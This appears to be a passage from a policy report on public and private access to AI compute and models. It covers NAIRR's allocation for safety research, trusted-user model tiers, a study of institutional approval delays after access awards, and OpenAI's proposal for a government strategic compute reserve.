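NAIRR initially gave safety research priority, but it doesn't appear to have reserved a fixed amount of computing time for it. According to the NAIRR Pilot, the first call for proposals emphasised "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI" and gave other projects secondary consideration. ALCF's *NAIRR Program* lists safety as one of 13 focus areas from May 2024, alongside topics such as cancer treatment and manufacturing. By September 2025 there were six areas, one of which combined interpretability, security and trust with methods for scientific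 discovery.

We found no published total for public compute reserved for AI safety, in the United States or elsewhere. CSET's estimate for NAIRR's first AI projects gives an upper limit for that early period, because it includes some projects with aims other than safety. Together, those projects received about a fifth of the compute that Apertus needed.

Reserving just a tenth of the 1,360 H100-class chips at NAIRR's university centres for safety research would provide about 1.2 million GPU-hours a year, enough for 100 projects of the typical size in Hao and colleagues' survey. Reviewers would need a narrow definition of safety, because otherwise applicants would use the label for ordinary work on making models more capable or reliable.

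### Models for trusted users

Companies can widen access to their best models without releasing the weights or giving anyone chips. Anthropic offers the same underlying model in two versions, which it describes in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Anyone can use Claude Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos. Successful applicants therefore get an equally intelligent model that refuses less of their legitimate work.

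Anthropic had already tried a narrower arrangement through Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model. OpenAI offers its most advanced cybersecurity models to organisations with verified responsibility for defence through Trusted Access for Cyber, according to a letter to Congress from its chief global affairs officer (Lehane, 2026).

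A company that limits access to verified users can later withdraw that access, whereas it can't recall published weights. These schemes can still fail if a verified user leaks a password or misuses the model. Checking that someone works for a hospital doesn't reveal what they intend to do. The company also decides who deserves access, even when the applicant is a competitor or wants to study the company's failings.

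Small organisations may be left out even though they face the same attacks as large ones. A rural hospital may have no security specialist who could apply for access to a restricted model or use it well. It would benefit only if its software suppliers took part and sent it the resulting fixes. Independent researchers and people in countries that a company doesn't serve have fewer ways to get access. Public programmes such as NAIRR also exclude many of them.

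### Winning access without permission to use it

Researchers can also win access to a model and then find that they lack their own institution's permission to use it. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, calls this the *authorization gap*. Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University in New York, examined the public terms of ten programmes that give researchers access to AI models or computing power. AI companies ran six of them, universities and an academic consortium ran three, and the tenth was NAIRR.

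Lavinda expected to find many hidden requirements but found only three across all ten programmes, using two separate AI-assisted readings of the documents. Nine programmes stated who could apply, and five admitted only certain types of institution. The programmes said much less about what happens after an award. Six did not state how long access would last, and seven reported no measure of whether recipients used it or what they achieved. In eight or nine, depending on the reading, the terms did not clearly establish that a winner could start the intended work without further action by an institution. That count includes unclear cases as well as confirmed obstacles, and the two readings matched for only half of the programmes.

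The paper also follows one award that Lavinda won, which gave a research group 25 places to use an AI company's model. The university required staff to consult its technology office before acquiring AI products, even free ones. Lavinda asked whether supervised students could use the model with public data and received an automatic ticket. The university had sent no substantive reply after 18 days, and still had not when Lavinda published the paper.

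The case shows how a company could count 25 places as awarded while the planned group work remained on hold. But Lavinda was a participant in it, and one case can't show how common such delays are. Delays matter more when access is short. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program approves standard access for a year but high-risk access for about six months, so an 18-day wait could use up a tenth of a high-risk term.

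University reviews can still be worthwhile, since staff may need to protect patients' data or check a supplier's terms. Lavinda recommends that universities name the person who decides and say how long a decision should take. Programmes should report how many winners start using their access, how long that takes and how many are still using it after, for example, 90 days. These figures would help governments judge whether allocating more chips would achieve more than hiring another person to handle approvals.

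### Strategic compute

OpenAI's proposal for *strategic compute* would expand computing power for the government, but not for universities or start-ups. In the letter of 26 May 2026, Lehane asks Congress for a dedicated supply of chips, data centres, energy and technical staff so that the government can run frontier models for national security. Lehane compares this to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the US emergency oil stockpile, and cites Los Alamos National Laboratory, which used its Venado supercomputer to run OpenAI's o3 model for security research.

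Nagar and Eaves want public compute for people who produce knowledge that everyone can use. Public research and a strategic reserve need different machines. A university machine provides the most value when researchers keep it busy, while a reserve needs spare capacity for an emergency. Security agencies also need secrecy, which conflicts with universities' expectation of open results. Researchers could use some of the spare capacity between emergencies, though Lehane doesn't propose this.

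The comparison with oil has limits, and Lehane acknowledges differences. Stored oil remains useful for years, but chips soon go out of date. Lehane asks for "refreshable" compute, which implies that the government would have to keep replacing the chips. OpenAI would probably gain from this spending, since it sells the kind of models the government would run on them.

A larger government supply might help defenders prepare for attacks, but it would not slow the development of frontier models. It could also make public research computing more expensive, because security agencies and universities would compete for the same scarce chips.
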